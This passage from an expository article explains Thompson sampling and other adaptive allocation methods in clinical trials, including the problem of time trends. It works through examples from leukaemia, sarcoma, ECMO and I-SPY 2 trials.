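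*Stabilizing Thompson Sampling* gives weight to the hypothesis that the treatments are equally good. Suppose this hypothesis has a weight of one half, and a doctor who draws it tosses a coin to choose the treatment. If the first treatment is 90% likely to be better given that they differ, it goes to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70% of patients instead of 90%. This pull toward an even split fades by itself as evidence of a difference builds up.

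None of these methods deals fully with patients who change over time. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but success rates rise from 25% among the first hundred patients to 45% among the next hundred because healthier people join. If treatment A gets 50 of the first hundred patients and 90 of the second, it succeeds in 38% of its patients and B in 28%. In Thall and colleagues' simulations, a gradual rise of 20 percentage points doubled the rate at which Thompson sampling trials declared one of two equal treatments better, from 18% to 36%. Under equal allocation with the same stopping rule, the rate stayed at about 25%. The analysis is misspecified here because all its hypotheses assume constant success rates.

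One remedy for time trends is to compare only patients who joined at about the same time. Another is to keep the recorded outcomes fixed, simulate the random allocation thousands of times, and count how often a difference as large as the observed one appears by chance. Robertson and colleagues report that this method protects against unknown time trends but can be less likely to detect a real difference.

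### Trials with real patients

*Adaptive designs in clinical trials* describes a leukaemia trial by Giles and colleagues, who compared a standard drug combination with two new ones in elderly patients. They started with equal allocation and held the standard treatment's share at one third while all three treatments were in use. After 24 patients, one new combination's share had fallen to about 7%, so they dropped it. They stopped the trial after 34 patients. The standard treatment had succeeded in 10 of 18 patients, the remaining new combination in 3 of 11, and the dropped one in none of 5.

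More than half of the patients therefore got the treatment that looked best. Given these results and a flat prior on each success rate, there is about an 8% chance that the second new combination is better than the standard treatment, and about a 2% chance that the dropped one is. Researchers can count the mistakes caused by early bad luck in a simulation, but they can't identify them from a single real trial, because a good treatment dropped too early has the same kind of record as a bad one. For example, a treatment that works half the time fails in all of its first five patients about 3% of the time.

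Thall and colleagues describe their own trial comparing one chemotherapy drug with a combination of two in patients with soft tissue sarcoma. After 30 patients with equal allocation, a website used the posterior for success and failure to calculate separate assignment probabilities for four kinds of patient. Treatment failed in 53% of the 73 patients who got the combination and 80% of the 49 who got the single drug.

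The allocation was less sound than these figures suggest, because staff often entered patients' details wrongly. The final counts imply that the website listed at least 16 of the 122 patients in the wrong group. It gave the combination a probability of 96% instead of 52% for one group, and 66% instead of 97% for another. Thall and colleagues attribute the lack of harm to luck, because the combination turned out to be better for all four groups. They recommend that a second person check any data that affect allocation.

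Larger trials have since used Bayesian adaptive allocation, including I-SPY 2 in breast cancer and REMAP-CAP in pneumonia and later COVID-19. These trials also add and drop treatments, so their results can't show the effect of the allocation rule alone. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (2025) describes a new design in which some patients go on to a second stage of treatment. Allocation can then depend on the probability that a whole sequence of treatments is best, much as an agent can draw a hypothesis and follow its policy for several steps.

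The trial that did most to discourage adaptive allocation used randomised play-the-winner, not Thompson sampling. Doctors ran it in the 1980s to test ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, on critically ill newborn babies. Eleven babies got ECMO and survived, and one got conventional treatment and died. With a flat prior on both survival rates, there is about a 1% chance that conventional treatment was better. A doctor already certain that 80% of such babies survive with conventional treatment would put that chance at 7%. The conclusion depends heavily on such prior beliefs because only one baby got conventional treatment. This imbalance prompted a second trial with fixed randomisation. According to Robertson and colleagues, the controversy kept adaptive allocation rare for about twenty years.

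Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive versus fixed designs in confirmatory clinical trials*, report that some people still associate adaptive trials with that controversy. They want researchers to justify either kind of design for each trial instead of treating fixed allocation as the default. They also point out that doctors must see results soon enough to act on them. If a treatment's results take two years to appear and all the patients join within one, the last patient's allocation is no better informed than the first's.
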